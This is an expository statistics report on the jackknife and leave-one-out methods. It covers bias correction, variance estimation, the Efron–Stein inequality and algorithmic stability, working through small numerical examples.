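# The jackknife, leave-one-out reasoning and the stability of learning algorithms

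## Samples, estimators, learning algorithms and one-point changes

The jackknife is a statistical method for assessing how biased and how variable an estimate is. It recomputes the estimate n times, leaving out a different one of the n observations each time, and calculates the bias and variability from the changes. A similar procedure in machine learning trains a model on all but one example, tests it on that example, and repeats this for every example in the data set. The average result estimates how well the model will do on new data. Later theory uses the same idea to give a guarantee. If removing one example provably changes an algorithm's output very little, its performance on the training data is unlikely to be far from its performance on new data.

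Everything in this report concerns what we can learn about a procedure by removing a single observation and seeing how the output changes. This is useful because data usually come as a single sample. Someone who could collect a thousand fresh samples would compute the estimate on each and look at the spread. When there is only one sample of n observations, leaving out each observation in turn gives n slightly different data sets and requires only extra computing time.

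The sample average doesn't need this exercise, because a textbook formula gives its standard error (how far it typically falls from the true mean) from the same data. Efron and Gong (1983) point out in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* that this formula has no obvious extension to other estimators, so even a correlation coefficient needs a different method.

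### Samples and estimators

A sample S is a set of n observations. Unless stated otherwise, they are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The running example is the sample 2, 4, 6, 12, so n = 4.

An estimator is a rule that computes a guess at an unknown quantity from a sample. The sample mean, for example, estimates the mean of the distribution the data came from. For the running sample, it is 6. Suppose the distribution has mean 7 and variance 20. Then the estimate is off by 1.

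The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over all possible samples and the true value. The sample mean is unbiased. The standard example of a biased estimator is the variance that divides by n, which is the average squared deviation from the sample mean. Here the squared deviations are 16, 4, 0 and 36, so the estimate is 14. Sawyer (2005) notes in *Resampling Data* that this estimator averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance over all samples. With four observations and a true variance of 20, that average is 15, so the bias is −5. The estimator is too low on average because it measures deviations from the sample's own mean, which is the value that minimizes the sum of squared deviations, rather than from the true mean.

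The variance of an estimator, as distinct from the variance of the data, measures how much the estimator changes from one sample to the next. For the sample mean, it equals the variance of the distribution divided by n. Here that is 20/4 = 5, so the mean of four observations typically differs from the distribution's mean by a little over 2. An unbiased estimator can still be useless if its variance is large.

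Leaving out one observation of the running sample gives these values:

| Observation removed | Observations left | Mean | Change from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 6, 12 | 7.33 | +1.33 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 12 | 6.67 | +0.67 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | −2 |

Sawyer does the same arithmetic for 1, 2, 3, 4, but the less even sample shows more clearly what one unusual observation does. Removing an observation x changes the mean by (6 − x)/3, so removing the 12 changes it most, and removing the 6, which equals the mean, does not change it. The jackknife uses the average of such leave-one-out values to estimate bias and their spread to estimate variance.

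### Learning algorithms and their errors

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) treats a learning algorithm as a function that takes a sample and returns another function, the prediction rule or fitted model. Each example in the sample is a pair, an input and its label. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule gives a new point the label of the closest point in the sample. Efron and Gong use an even simpler algorithm, whose examples have no inputs, that predicts the next observation by the mean of the ones so far. Trained on 2, 4, 6, 12, it returns the rule "predict 6".

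The loss measures how bad a prediction is on one example. With squared-error loss, predicting 6 when the new observation is 9 gives a loss of (9 − 6)² = 9. For yes/no labels, the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

Risk is the expected loss of the fitted model on a new example from the same distribution. If the true mean is 7 and the true variance is 20, the rule "predict 6" has risk 20 + (6 − 7)² = 21. In practice we can't compute the risk, because it depends on the unknown distribution, but we can compute the training error, which is the average loss on the examples used to fit the model. For "predict 6" the training error is the average of 16, 4, 0 and 36, which is again 14.

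Risk minus training error is the generalisation gap, here 21 − 14 = 7. Efron and Gong give the mean predictor's expected squared error on a new observation as (n + 1)/n times the variance, which is 25 in the example. The training error is the divide-by-n variance, which averages 15, so the gap averages 10. Half of this comes from the earlier bias of −5, which arises because the fitted mean sits too close to its own sample. The other half is the variance of the sample mean, which is the average extra error from predicting with the sample mean (here 6) instead of the best constant (7). At least in this small case, the statistician's bias and variance and the learning theorist's generalisation gap come from the same arithmetic.

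Training error can be much more misleading than this. The nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error whenever all the points are distinct, because each point is its own nearest neighbour. Devroye and Wagner (1979) observe in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* that this happens whatever the rule's true probability of error. Training error can also exceed the true error rate. When Efron and Gong simulated Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard two-class method, on training sets of 14 points, this happened in many individual trials, although the true error rate was about ten percentage points higher on average.

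### When order does not matter

A symmetric algorithm gives the same output whatever the order of the examples. Predicting the mean of the observations is symmetric, but predicting the last observation in the list is not. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, extend the definition to randomized algorithms, which count as symmetric if reordering the examples leaves the probabilities of the possible outputs unchanged. They call the assumption very mild, and any algorithm can satisfy it by first shuffling its data at random. When the draws are independent and the algorithm is symmetric, what holds on average for deleting the first example also holds for deleting any other.

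Exchangeability is the matching property of the data. Observations are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and some dependent draws are too. For example, when four cards are dealt from a shuffled deck, each card affects what the others can be, but the fourth is as likely to be an ace as the first, and any sequence of four is as likely as the same cards in another order. Devroye and Wagner need exchangeability for one step of a proof, and where their sequence isn't exchangeable, they shuffle it at random to make it so.

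Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, since today's resembles yesterday's more than last month's. Deleting a day from the middle also disrupts the dependence between days, which is why Chambers (2012), in *Jackknife Estimation of Stationary Autoregressive Models*, uses unbroken stretches of a time series instead of deleting single observations.

### Three ways to change one point

The simplest change is to remove one observation, which reduces the sample size from n to n − 1, as in the table above. The procedure then runs again on the remaining observations. The jackknife and the leave-one-out error both use this change.

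Replacement swaps an observation for a fresh draw from the same distribution, keeping the sample size at n. If 8 replaces 12 in the sample 2, 4, 6, 12, the mean drops from 6 to 5. Proofs often use this version because the old and new samples have the same distribution and formulas that depend on n need no adjustment.

*The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, uses a smaller change than removing an observation. Every observation starts with a weight of 1/n, and removing one amounts to setting its weight to zero. Jaeckel lowers the weight only slightly and asks how fast the estimate moves in the limit as the reduction shrinks to zero. The estimator has to be defined for weighted data, so the mean becomes the weighted sum of the observations divided by the sum of the weights. Lowering the weight of the 12 from 0.25 to 0.24 reduces the mean from 6 to about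 5.94. In the limit, the mean falls at a rate of 6 per unit of weight, which is the distance from 12 to the mean.

Extending that rate over the whole weight of 0.25 predicts a fall of 1.5, but removing the observation produces a fall of 2. For the mean, the actual change is always n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, a factor of 1.33 with four observations and 1.01 with a hundred. Jaeckel took the limit mainly for theoretical reasons, since derivatives make the large-sample behaviour easier to work out. Derivatives also save computation when the model is slow to fit, because one fit and some calculus can approximate the results of n refits.

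Removal and replacement are closely related. Suppose that removing any one example, from any sample of size n, changes the loss at any test point by at most β. Take a sample S and a second sample S′ that differs from it in one observation. The two have n − 1 observations in common; call that shared sample S⁻. Write ℓ(S, z) for the loss at the test point z of the model fitted to S. Going from S to S′ by way of S⁻ takes two removals, one of them run backwards, and so

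|ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S′, z)| ≤ |ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S⁻, z)| + |ℓ(S⁻, z) − ℓ(S′, z)| ≤ 2β.

Bousquet and Elisseeff use this comparison to pass from one kind of change to the other. If γ is the largest change that a replacement can cause, then γ is at most 2β. In the running example, the shared sample is 2, 4, 6, with mean 4. The mean falls from 6 to 4 and then rises to 5, moving a total of 3, although 6 and 5 differ by only 1.

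The factor of two is not always needed. If all observations lie between 0 and 12 and the loss is the absolute error, the mean of four observations has β = 3 and γ = 3. A bound for replacement does not imply one for removal without a further condition relating the algorithm's behaviour at sizes n and n − 1. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts 0 when the sample has an even number of observations and 12 when the number is odd. Replacing an observation never changes the output, so γ = 0, but removing one always changes it.

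Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only one-point changes because they want a condition that is easy to check. Kearns and Ron give a more substantial reason for studying such changes. If losing one example can make an algorithm produce a rule with a much larger error, then testing the rules fitted without one example reveals little about how good the rule fitted to all of them is. Some insensitivity must therefore be assumed, and the difficulty is choosing a version weak enough for real algorithms to satisfy and strong enough to prove something.

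### A short chronology

Maurice Quenouille introduced the jackknife in 1949 to correct bias. According to *Bias in parametric estimation* (2013), his 1956 paper built the correction from the average of all n leave-one-out estimates, the form still in use. In 1958 John Tukey noticed that the same estimates could be used to estimate variance, and he named the method. Chambers quotes a 1964 explanation that a boy scout's jackknife is "symbolic of a rough-and-ready instrument". Learning theorists took up leave-one-out estimates twenty years after Tukey. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied rules that classify a point using only its k nearest neighbours in the sample. They proved that the mean squared difference between leave-one-out error and risk is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the distribution.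 In 1979 Devroye and Wagner found bounds for the same rules whose probability of failure shrinks exponentially with n. Their *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules* (1979) considers rules in which sample points vote with weights that depend on their distance. Kearns and Ron (1997) used a weaker condition, which requires only that the error of the fitted rule stay steady, even if the rule itself changes a great deal. Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability (2002) is a stronger condition that limits the change in loss for every sample and every test point at once. Many methods that penalise complicated models, including support vector machines, satisfy it.

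## Estimating and reducing bias

Many estimators have a bias that shrinks as the sample grows, so leaving out one observation makes the bias slightly larger. Quenouille proposed measuring this increase, using it to estimate the whole bias, and subtracting that estimate.

### Where the formula comes from

Write F for the estimate from the full sample of n observations and θ for the true value. Suppose the average of F over all possible samples has the form

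E[F] = θ + a/n + b/n² + …

where a and b depend on the distribution but not on n. A leave-one-out estimate uses n − 1 observations, so its average is θ + a/(n − 1) + b/(n − 1)² + …. Let L be the mean of the n leave-one-out estimates. Each of them has the same expectation as L, but, as Baron notes in *Notes on Jackknife*, averaging them reduces the variance. Subtracting one expectation from the other gives

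E[L − F] = a/(n − 1) − a/n + … = a/(n(n − 1)) + …

The main part of the bias is a/n, which is n − 1 times this difference. Quenouille's estimate of the bias is therefore (n − 1)(L − F), and subtracting it from F gives the corrected estimate, nF − (n − 1)L. This cancels the 1/n term, and the next term leaves −b/(n(n − 1)), so the remaining bias shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n.

Deming (1963), in *On the Correction of Mathematical Bias by Use of Replicated Designs*, draws this as a graph. The horizontal axis shows 1/n, so zero represents an infinitely large sample, which would have no bias. A straight line through L, plotted at 1/(n − 1), and F, plotted at 1/n, meets the vertical axis at the corrected estimate. The graph also shows where the factor n − 1 comes from. With ten observations, the two points are 1/9 − 1/10 = 1/90 apart, and F is 1/10 from zero, which is nine times as far.

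The derivation depends on the expansion in powers of 1/n, and Quenouille's 1956 paper gave conditions under which that expansion holds. The estimator must be a smooth function of a fixed number of unbiased estimates of cumulants (the mean, the variance and further quantities that describe a distribution's shape). Those cumulants must be finite, and the estimator must converge to θ. Quenouille also explained that bias is common because a function of an unbiased estimate is usually biased.

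### The variance: an exact correction

For the running sample 2, 4, 6, 12, the variance that divides by n is 14. Leaving out each observation gives:

| Observation removed | Observations left | Divide-by-n variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 6, 12 | 11.56 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 12 | 16.89 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 12 | 18.67 |
| 12 | 2, 4, 6 | 2.67 |

The last column averages 12.44, which is 1.56 below 14. Multiplying this difference by n − 1 = 3 gives an estimated bias of −4.67, close to the true bias of −5 if the true variance is 20. The corrected estimate is 14 + 4.67 = 18.67. The usual unbiased formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, also gives 56/3 = 18.67.

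The two agree for every sample. Let Q be the sum of squared deviations from the mean, and let d be the deviation of the observation we remove. Removing it takes d² out of the sum. It also shifts the mean by d/(n − 1), and measuring the other n − 1 observations from their own mean lowers the sum by a further d²/(n − 1). The new sum is Q − nd²/(n − 1), and dividing it by n − 1 gives the leave-one-out variance. For that observation,

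n × (full value) − (n − 1) × (leave-one-out value) = Q − (Q − nd²/(n − 1)) = nd²/(n − 1).

Sawyer calls this quantity a pseudovalue. In the running sample the pseudovalues are 21.33, 5.33, 0 and 48. The corrected estimate is always the average of the n pseudovalues. Since the values of d² add up to Q, that average is Q/(n − 1).

The bias of the divide-by-n variance is exactly −σ²/n, where σ² is the true variance. The expansion therefore has a = −σ² and b = 0, and the jackknife removes its only term, leaving no bias.

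Similarly, when an estimator multiplies one average by another, the bias comes from products in which both factors come from the same observation, and the jackknife removes exactly those products. *Higher-Order Debiased Estimators for General Treatment Models* (2026) shows that, for a target with this kind of product form, the jackknife-corrected estimator is the same as one that averages over groups of distinct observations.

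### Ratios: an approximate correction

A ratio of two means usually has bias at every order, because its denominator is uncertain. *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a quantity that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its mean is 1, but the mean of its reciprocal is 4/3.

The reciprocal of the average of n such draws estimates a quantity whose true value is 1. The estimate's expectation is 1.1048 for three draws and 1.075 for four. With n = 4, the jackknife-corrected estimate has expectation 4 × 1.075 − 3 × 1.1048 = 0.986. The correction changes the bias from 0.075 to −0.014, overshooting slightly because b is positive.

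Nayak and colleagues study this bias because many optimisers that train language models divide by noisy averages at every step. They describe a jackknife correction that leaves out one slice of the training batch at a time. For their main results, they instead use a correction based on a variance formula, which needs less computation, and they also compute the numerator and denominator from different slices. Together these changes lowered the loss on held-out text by 0.07 to 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for a model with half a billion parameters. The results show that correcting such biases can be useful, but they don't measure the effect of the jackknife itself.

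In a survey for a telephone company, Deming estimated the average cost of repairing certain equipment on its poles by dividing the total cost by the number of items, then corrected this ratio for bias. The survey consisted of ten subsamples of the same design, so he left out a whole subsample at a time. The full estimate was $85.97 and the leave-one-out average was $86.06. The estimated bias is nine times the unrounded difference, or 77 cents, and subtracting it from the full estimate gives $85.20.

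The jackknife also corrects the standard deviation only approximately, because taking a square root introduces new bias. In *Resampling Methods*, a sample of 20 values has a standard deviation of 1.033 when the variance is calculated by dividing by n and 1.060 when dividing by n − 1. Jackknifing these estimates gives 1.096 and 1.097. Both corrected estimators are still biased, but the choice of divisor now hardly matters.

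### Removing higher-order terms

Cancelling b/n² as well requires a third sample size. Simply applying the same formula twice doesn't work. The leftover −b/(n(n − 1)) becomes b/((n − 1)(n − 2)), which is slightly larger and has the opposite sign. The second round needs weights of n/2 and −(n − 2)/2 instead of n and −(n − 1). The two rounds together give

(n²/2)F − (n − 1)²L + ((n − 2)²/2)L₂,

where L₂ is the average estimate over all samples with two observations left out.

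Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series*, give a general rule for combining estimates from r different sample sizes. The weight on the estimate from size nᵢ is the product of nᵢ/(nᵢ − nⱼ) over the other sizes nⱼ. These weights add to 1 and cancel every bias term up to 1/n^(r−1). Schucany, Gray and Owen used the same reasoning in 1971 and wrote the weights as determinants.

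In the reciprocal example, the three-size version has expectation 8 × 1.075 − 9 × 1.1048 + 2 × 1.1667 = 0.990. This reduces the bias only slightly, from −0.014 to −0.010, and requires much larger weights. With a hundred observations the weights are 5,000, −9,801 and 4,802, so even tiny irregularities in the three averages can have large effects on the estimate.

Sample sizes that are further apart keep the weights small. For example, n and n/2 give weights of 2 and −1. *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models* (2026) takes this approach with panel data, which follow many people or firms over time. It divides the time span into equal blocks and computes the estimate on the first block, the first two, and so on, using enough blocks to cancel as many bias terms as the user wants.

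### The price in variance

An estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so removing bias reduces the error only if the variance rises by less than the squared bias. Suppose we estimate the variance of a normal distribution from four observations, and the true variance is 20. The divide-by-n estimator has squared bias 25 and variance 150, for a mean squared error of 175. The jackknife correction multiplies every estimate by 4/3, which removes the bias but raises the variance, and therefore the mean squared error, to about 267.

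In the reciprocal example, by contrast, correction reduces the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.090. It leaves the largest possible overestimate, 2, unchanged but lowers the more common overestimate from 1.33 to 1.13. Correction can therefore either increase or reduce the error.

The bias is often too small to matter. *Resampling Methods* works through a trial in which eight people wore hormone patches from an old and a new factory. The estimate of interest is a ratio of means, −0.0713, with an estimated bias of 0.0080, so the corrected estimate is −0.0793. The standard error, which the same leave-one-out values also provide, is 0.106, about thirteen times the estimated bias. Efron and Gong found a similar pattern in simulations of a correlation coefficient with n = 14. The jackknife's estimate of the bias averaged −0.017, close to the true value of −0.014, but its standard deviation was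 0.040, so the correction computed from a single sample is mostly noise.

Recent results also suggest that correcting bias does not automatically reduce total error. *Sharp Debiasing for Smooth Functional Estimation in Banach Spaces* (2026) compares several corrections in ten simulated settings, with between 2 and 63 dimensions and 100 repetitions each. In all ten, the jackknife's mean squared error was 0.3% to 0.7% higher than the uncorrected estimator's. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) uses a jackknife to estimate how much of the variation in a simulation's output comes from particular inputs. The estimator is exactly unbiased, but its mean squared error falls no faster as computing time increases.

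The standard weights do not account for variance. *An approximately minimum variance jackknife* extends the generalised method to reduce variance as well as bias when information about the data's covariance is available.

A correction that works on average can make a particular estimate worse. Sawyer jackknifes the logarithm of the variance of 16 observations from a distribution where the true value is 1.609. The original estimate, 1.970, is too high, and the correction raises it to 2.004. Taking the logarithm makes estimates too low on average, so an upward correction is reasonable, but this sample was unusually spread out.

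### When the expansion fails

The terms after a/n must really be small. Jiao and colleagues show what happens otherwise with Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability that adds up −p ln p over the categories of a variable, where p is a category's probability. Replacing p by the observed proportion gives an estimate of each term that is too low on average by

(1 − p)/(2n) + (1/p − p)/(12n²) + …

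For a fixed p, the second part soon becomes negligible as n grows. But for a rare category with p = 1/n, it is about 1/(12n), the same order as the first. The worst-case bias over all values of p therefore remains of order 1/n after the jackknife. Adding more sample sizes doesn't change this order as long as the weights stay bounded. For some specially constructed functions, the bias and variance of the delete-one version grow without limit as n increases.

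Economists estimate quantiles, such as the level below which 40% of outcomes fall, for N individuals observed T times each. Every individual has a separate baseline, which must be estimated from only T observations, and this causes a bias of order 1/T. In *Quantile Methods in Large Panels with Fixed Effects*, Arellano, Higgins and Weidner (2026) found that the jackknife that leaves out one period at a time doesn't remove this bias.

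The reason is that the coefficient of 1/T², the counterpart of b, depends on rounding. With 20 periods, 40% is exactly 8 observations, but with 19 it is 7.6. The coefficient therefore jumps when one period is dropped, and the jackknife multiplies the resulting error by roughly T. This turns an error of order 1/T² into one of order 1/T, the same order as the bias the jackknife was supposed to remove.

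Arellano and colleagues could restore the bias correction by modifying the weights, but the variance then rose from order 1/(NT) to order 1/N, so observing each individual for more periods did little to improve precision. Averaging over all subsamples of half the periods removed the leading bias without this increase in variance. Non-smooth statistics cause other problems for the jackknife, but they don't always prevent bias correction.

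In Baron's example, five captured tanks have serial numbers 16, 47, 80, 145 and 220, and the largest number is used to estimate how many tanks exist. This estimate is too low unless the sample includes the last tank. Four of the leave-one-out maxima are 220 and the other is 145, so they average 205. The jackknife-corrected estimate is 5 × 220 − 4 × 205 = 280. If the numbers are spread evenly from zero to the total, the correction reduces the average shortfall with five tanks from a sixth of the total to a thirtieth.

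This only works if every tank is equally likely to turn up in the sample. If the newest tanks had not yet reached the front, both the full sample and the leave-one-out samples would miss them. Capturing more tanks would only bring the estimate closer to the highest serial number at the front. This error doesn't depend on n, so it cancels in L − F and the jackknife can't detect it.

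## Estimating variance

Quenouille used the average of the leave-one-out estimates to correct bias. Tukey used their spread to estimate variance by converting each estimate into a number that behaves roughly like a separate observation.

### Pseudo-values

As before, F is the estimate from all n observations and L is the average of the leave-one-out estimates. Write Lᵢ for the estimate without observation i. The pseudo-value for that observation is

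pᵢ = nF − (n − 1)Lᵢ.

When F is the sample mean, nF is the sum of all the observations and (n − 1)Lᵢ is the sum of all except observation i, so the pseudo-value is observation i itself. In the running sample 2, 4, 6, 12, removing the 12 leaves a mean of 4, so its pseudo-value is 4 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 12.

More generally, if the statistic is the average of g(x) over the sample, for some function g, then the pseudo-value for x is g(x). Many other statistics behave almost like averages in large samples, so each pseudo-value depends mainly on its own observation. This is why Tukey treated the pseudo-values as n roughly independent observations whose mean is close to the true value.

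The pseudo-values are not exactly independent, because all of them contain F, but the dependence can be very weak. For the divide-by-n variance of normal data, the correlation between two pseudo-values is 1/(n − 1)², which is 1/9 with four observations and about 0.0001 with a hundred.

### The variance formula

The usual estimate of the variance of a mean is s²/n, where s² is the sum of squared deviations divided by n − 1. Applied to the pseudo-values, whose average is p, this gives

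V = Σ(pᵢ − p)² / (n(n − 1)).

Jaeckel writes the same formula in terms of the leave-one-out estimates. Since pᵢ − p = −(n − 1)(Lᵢ − L), squaring brings in a factor of (n − 1)², and so

V = ((n − 1)/n) × Σ(Lᵢ − L)².

For the mean of the running sample, the leave-one-out values 7.33, 6.67, 6 and 4 have squared deviations of 1.78, 0.44, 0 and 4, which add up to 6.22. Multiplying by 3/4 gives a jackknife variance estimate of 4.67. The usual formula, s²/n, gives the same answer, 18.67/4 = 4.67. The jackknife standard error is the square root, 2.16.

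The jackknife multiplies the 6.22 by 3/4, whereas an ordinary variance would divide it by n − 1 = 3. The larger factor is needed because any two of the four leave-one-out values share all but one of their observations, so they lie much closer together than estimates from separate samples would. For the mean, each deviation is only 1/(n − 1) times the deviation of the observation removed. Dividing by n − 1 would give 2.07 here, less than half the correct figure. With a hundred observations, the result would be 98 times too small.

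The formula also works where no simple textbook formula exists. For the divide-by-n variance of the running sample, the pseudo-values 21.33, 5.33, 0 and 48 give V = 116 and a standard error of 10.8. Four observations therefore give only a very rough estimate of the variance of the distribution they came from.

For the mean, Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife divides the sum of squared deviations by n² instead of n(n − 1), which gives 3.5 instead of 4.67. With two separate samples, such as treated and untreated patients, it is less obvious what to leave out. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, concludes that the jackknife should leave out one observation at a time, from either sample, rather than every possible pair with one observation from each.

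### Tukey's interval

Tukey suggested turning the standard error into a confidence interval with Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that the standard error is itself an estimate. The interval is

p ± t√V,

where t comes from the tables for n − 1 degrees of freedom. With four observations and 95% confidence, t is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. For the mean of the running sample, the interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9. This is the ordinary t interval for a mean, which has exactly 95% coverage when the data are normal.

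Other statistics have no such guarantee. The interval for the variance of the running sample extends from −15.6 to 53.0, although a variance can't be negative. Efron calls Tukey's use of the t tables a "rather optimistic assumption", because the theory that supports it applies only to large samples, where the t and normal distributions are nearly the same. Except for the mean, he sees no better justification for the t tables than for the normal ones.

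Sawyer measured the coverage of jackknife intervals by simulating 10,000 samples of 20 observations for each case. He used multipliers from the normal distribution, which are slightly smaller than those from Student's t distribution.

| Quantity estimated | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| Logarithm of the variance | 93.9% | 97.8% |
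| Correlation coefficient | 90.2% | 95.6% |

Student's multiplier for 20 observations is 2.09, so Tukey's version would have made the 95% intervals about 7% wider and recovered some of the missing coverage. Taking logarithms helps because it reduces the effect of occasional very large sample variances, and it also rules out negative limits. In Sawyer's example with 16 observations and a true variance of 5, the interval for the logarithm converts back to an interval of 4.4 to 12.4 for the variance. These distributions were fairly well behaved, and Sawyer expects worse results from smaller samples or distributions with heavier tails.

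The method has firmer support in large samples. Jaeckel considers data that can take a fixed number of equally likely values, and statistics that change smoothly with the weight on each value. He proves that such a statistic is approximately normal when n is large, and that nV converges to the correct limit. Miller (1974), in *An Unbalanced Jackknife*, shows that the standard error is also consistent for functions of linear regression coefficients when each deletion removes one row of data.

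Efron notes that deleting rows does not use the common assumption that the errors have the same distribution at every input. The jackknife therefore remains valid when that assumption is false, but is less precise than it could be when the assumption is true. The smoothness of the statistic matters more. The median is not smooth, and for it V does not converge to the right value however large the sample is.

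### Why the estimate tends to be too large

Each leave-one-out value uses n − 1 observations, so the values most directly estimate the variance of the statistic at that sample size. The natural estimate is Σ(Lᵢ − L)². Multiplying it by (n − 1)/n adjusts for the one extra observation in the full sample, assuming that variance is proportional to 1/n, as it is for the mean.

Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, proved that the natural jackknife estimate is, on average, at least as large as the variance it estimates. The theorem covers any symmetric statistic of independent observations from one distribution, provided the statistic has finite variance.

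The proof splits the statistic into parts. Let m = n − 1, and let T be the statistic computed from m observations. Then

T = μ + Σ A(Xᵢ) + Σ B(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …,

where the second sum runs over pairs, the next over triples, and so on. The constant μ is the average of T. The function A(x) is the amount by which the expected value of T changes when we learn that one observation equals x. B(x, y) is the further change when we learn two observations, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The later terms follow the same pattern.

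This construction ensures that each part averages to zero over any one of its observations when the others are held fixed. Two different parts are therefore uncorrelated: one of them must involve an observation that the other doesn't, and averaging over that observation makes their product zero. So the variances simply add:

Var(T) = V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + … + Vₘ,

where Vₖ is the total variance of all the parts that involve exactly k observations.

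To find the expectation of the jackknife sum, rewrite it using pairs of leave-one-out values:

Σ(Lᵢ − L)² = (1/n) × the sum of (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)² over all pairs.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, all with the same expectation, so the expected sum is (n − 1)/2 times the expected value of (L₁ − L₂)². L₁ omits observation 1 and L₂ omits observation 2, but they otherwise use the same data, so the parts that involve neither observation cancel in L₁ − L₂. This leaves the parts of L₁ that involve observation 2, minus the parts of L₂ that involve observation 1. These two groups are uncorrelated and have the same variance, W, so the expected value of (L₁ − L₂)² is 2W. The expected jackknife sum is therefore (n − 1)W, or mW.

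W is the variance of all the parts of T that involve one particular observation. Adding it up over all m observations counts a part that involves k observations k times, once for each of them. Hence

E[Σ(Lᵢ − L)²] = V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + … + mVₘ.

This exceeds Var(T) by V₂ + 2V₃ + 3V₄ + …, which can't be negative. The excess is zero only if every part of T that involves two or more observations vanishes, leaving a constant plus a sum of separate contributions from each observation. The mean and the proportion of observations above a fixed threshold both have this form.

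The divide-by-n variance is not a sum of terms that each depend on one observation, because squaring the sample mean produces products of pairs of observations. Suppose the data are normal with variance 20 and n = 4. Each leave-one-out value uses three observations and has variance 177.8, of which single-observation terms contribute V₁ = 118.5 and pairs contribute V₂ = 59.3. The jackknife sum counts V₂ twice and averages 237.0. The usual formula multiplies this sum by 3/4, which lowers the average to 177.8. The variance of the four-observation estimator is 150, so the formula is still 19% too high on average. The excess falls to 5% with 20 observations and 1% with 100.

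The overestimate can be far larger when the observations matter mainly in combination. For example, suppose a fair coin flip scores 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the statistic is the product of all the scores. Knowing only some of the scores doesn't help predict the product. All the variance is therefore in the part of the statistic that involves every observation, and the natural estimate is on average n − 1 times the true variance.

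The theorem applies only to the original statistic, but statisticians often report V as the variance of the bias-corrected estimate too. With four normal observations, the bias-corrected variance estimator has a variance of 267, while V averages 177.8. Tukey's interval is centred on the corrected estimate, so this underestimate makes the interval too narrow.

The adjustment from n − 1 observations to n can also go wrong. Suppose an estimator equals the sample mean when the sample size is even and zero when it is odd. With four observations, every leave-one-out value is zero, so V is zero even though the variance of the estimate is not. Ordinary estimators don't behave like this, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that V is too high.

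Simulations by Efron and Gong show that the bias can be small for a reasonable estimator. They took samples of 15 observations and computed a 25% trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the data. For normal data, the true standard error was 0.286 and the jackknife estimate averaged 0.280. This lower average is consistent with the theorem, which concerns variances, because the square roots of varying estimates average less than the square root of their average. The standard error estimates had a standard deviation of 0.084, which implies that their squares averaged about 4% above the true variance. For data from an exponential distribution, the same calculation gives about 7%.

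In both cases the jackknife was more variable than the bootstrap, Efron's alternative, which recomputes the estimate on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. The jackknife needs fewer computations because it in effect replaces the statistic with a linear approximation.

The jackknife can also bound the variance from below. *Iterated Jackknives and Two-Sided Variance Inequalities* (2019) derives upper and lower bounds by applying the jackknife repeatedly. Counting pairs of observations shows why this can work. A part that involves k observations contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a version of the jackknife based on pairs has the expectation V₂ + 3V₃ + 6V₄ + …. Subtracting this from V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + 4V₄ + … leaves V₁ + V₂ − 2V₄ − …, which can't be more than the true variance. Deslandes and Houdré (2024) also study both kinds of bound in *Variance Bounds*.

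### From an estimate to a general bound

The upward bias is a drawback for estimating standard errors accurately, but it is useful in proofs. Because the expected jackknife sum is at least as large as the variance, any limit on how much single observations can change a statistic also limits its variance. We can often work out such a limit from the definition of the statistic, without any data.

Steele (1986), in *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics*, gave the most convenient version. Let f be any function of n independent observations, and let fᵢ be its value after a fresh, independent draw from the same distribution replaces observation i. Then

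Var(f) ≤ ½ × Σ E[(f − fᵢ)²].

Most textbooks call this version the Efron–Stein inequality, according to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Efron_Stein_Inequality*, which contains a computer-checked proof. Some authors add Steele's name.

The earlier proof needs little change. Replacing observation i changes only the parts of f that involve it. The old and new versions of those parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the expected squared change is twice that variance, and the factor of ½ cancels the 2. The sum over i again counts each part once for every observation it involves. The function doesn't have to be symmetric, because the decomposition can use a different function for each set of observations.

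As an example, let f be the number of distinct values in n independent draws from one distribution. Hold all the draws except one fixed, and let q be the probability that a new draw differs from all of them. Replacing the remaining draw changes f by 1 if exactly one of the old and new draws is a new value, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The probability of a change is 2q(1 − q), which is never more than ½. Each draw therefore contributes at most ¼ to the bound, and

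Var(f) ≤ n/4.

This bound holds for every distribution, however many values are possible and however unequal their probabilities. In a hundred draws, the number of distinct values has a standard deviation of at most 5. For six rolls of a fair die, the bound n/4 is 1.5. Using the actual distribution of q lowers it to 1.35, while the true variance is 0.61.

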